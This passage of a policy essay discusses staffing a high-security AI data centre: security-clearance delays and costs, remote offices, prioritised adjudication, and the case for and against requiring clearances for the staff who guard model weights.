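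Memorandum 11 orders the creation of an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, which would draw on AI experts outside government to help with federal problems as needed. The memorandum doesn't guarantee them clearances, and the reserve isn't meant for the technicians and electricians who keep a data centre running.

#### Hiring where cleared people live

Most of the 150 people who work on weights and management networks for a Texas site could sit in a secure office near Washington, where cleared workers are easier to find. On the earlier assumptions, a vendor could hire 150 people there in about two months. Hiring the other 390 in Texas would take about a year, instead of the 16 months needed to hire all 540 there.

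The SL5 draft allows remote offices if they meet the same physical rules as the data centre. However, Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. A remote office would save the vendor four months of recruitment, but attackers could target its connection for years.

The vendor can sponsor nearby residents for the local jobs. They are less likely to leave than recruits who moved for a bonus, and a technical college could start training them while they wait for their clearances.

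#### Priority for chosen sites

DCSA could also process clearance applications from a few sites first. Nevo proposes faster clearances for key people in industry, mainly so that the government can share classified threat intelligence with them. Faster clearances could also help with staffing.

Most of the benefit would come at the adjudication stage, where contractors' Top Secret cases take an average of 126 days. If adjudicators finished the chosen cases in 30 days, the total wait would fall from 243 days to 147. With 540 people drawing full pay and doing no useful work while they wait, this would save about $13.5 million. Investigators would still have to do the same interviews and record checks.

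Prioritizing clearances for one site would barely delay other applicants, but fifty such sites would account for 19 percent of a year's Top Secret investigations. Prioritizing them all would delay applicants for intelligence and military jobs, and officials would have to decide whose work mattered more.

### Should AI staff have to hold clearances?

Some people think workarounds like these don't address the real problem. Gladstone AI, a company that studies the national security risks of AI, argued in 2025 that leading labs were far too exposed to Chinese espionage and that a national superintelligence project would need much stricter control over its staff. An article on ClearanceJobs goes further, saying that a secure AI programme is impossible without "cleared, vetted professionals developing, testing, and monitoring it". ClearanceJobs makes its money from the market for cleared workers,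 but the argument still deserves an answer.

Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to target these staff, and even a loyal researcher may give in if officials threaten their parents abroad. The government has information that employers lack, and clearance investigators can check such ties against intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues would like private vetting to work, but they concede most of this in saying that labs may need the government.

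Requiring clearances wouldn't by itself bring a company's model under the laws that can send people to prison for leaking classified information, because a clearance doesn't make the model classified. Someone who leaked it would face only ordinary trade-secret and computer-crime laws. For the classified-information laws to apply, the government would have to classify the model, which would greatly affect how the company could use or sell it.

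Opponents' first concern is losing talent. Many top researchers could not qualify because they aren't citizens, and Khawam and Schnabel warn that excluding them would send them to foreign competitors. They cite a count in which 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at US institutions. China runs programmes to recruit researchers like these, so a strict rule could help China recruit the people the rule was meant to guard against. In a study of security rules for frontier AI, RAND also warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

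Delays in clearing staff can themselves weaken security. A site that waits eight months for a network engineer may postpone updates, or leave one tired administrator to approve another's work without checking it properly. Managers under pressure also find exceptions. Microsoft's digital escorts, for example, began as a way around a staffing rule. The clearance process doesn't catch every insider, as Jack Teixeira's case shows.

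Much of this argument depends on how many dangerous applicants a clearance investigation would catch that a good private check would miss, and nobody has published that comparison. Undetected spies don't appear in the data, and private vetting at the SL5 level is too new to have a record.

Clearances are most justified for the about 150 people at a gigawatt site who could copy the weights or change the access controls. They are much less justified for a chiller mechanic, whom a locked door can keep away from the model. Researchers are the difficult group because they need to work closely with the model but often can't get a clearance.

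Part of the SL5 design could reduce the number of researchers who need clearances. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming in the part of the network that holds the weights, and code must pass tests and be digitally signed before it runs there. A lab could use the same barrier to let uncleared researchers write experiments outside, have cleared colleagues run them, and send back any unclassified results after a review. The uncleared researchers could no longer look inside the model and try something else a minute later, which is how they do much of their work.
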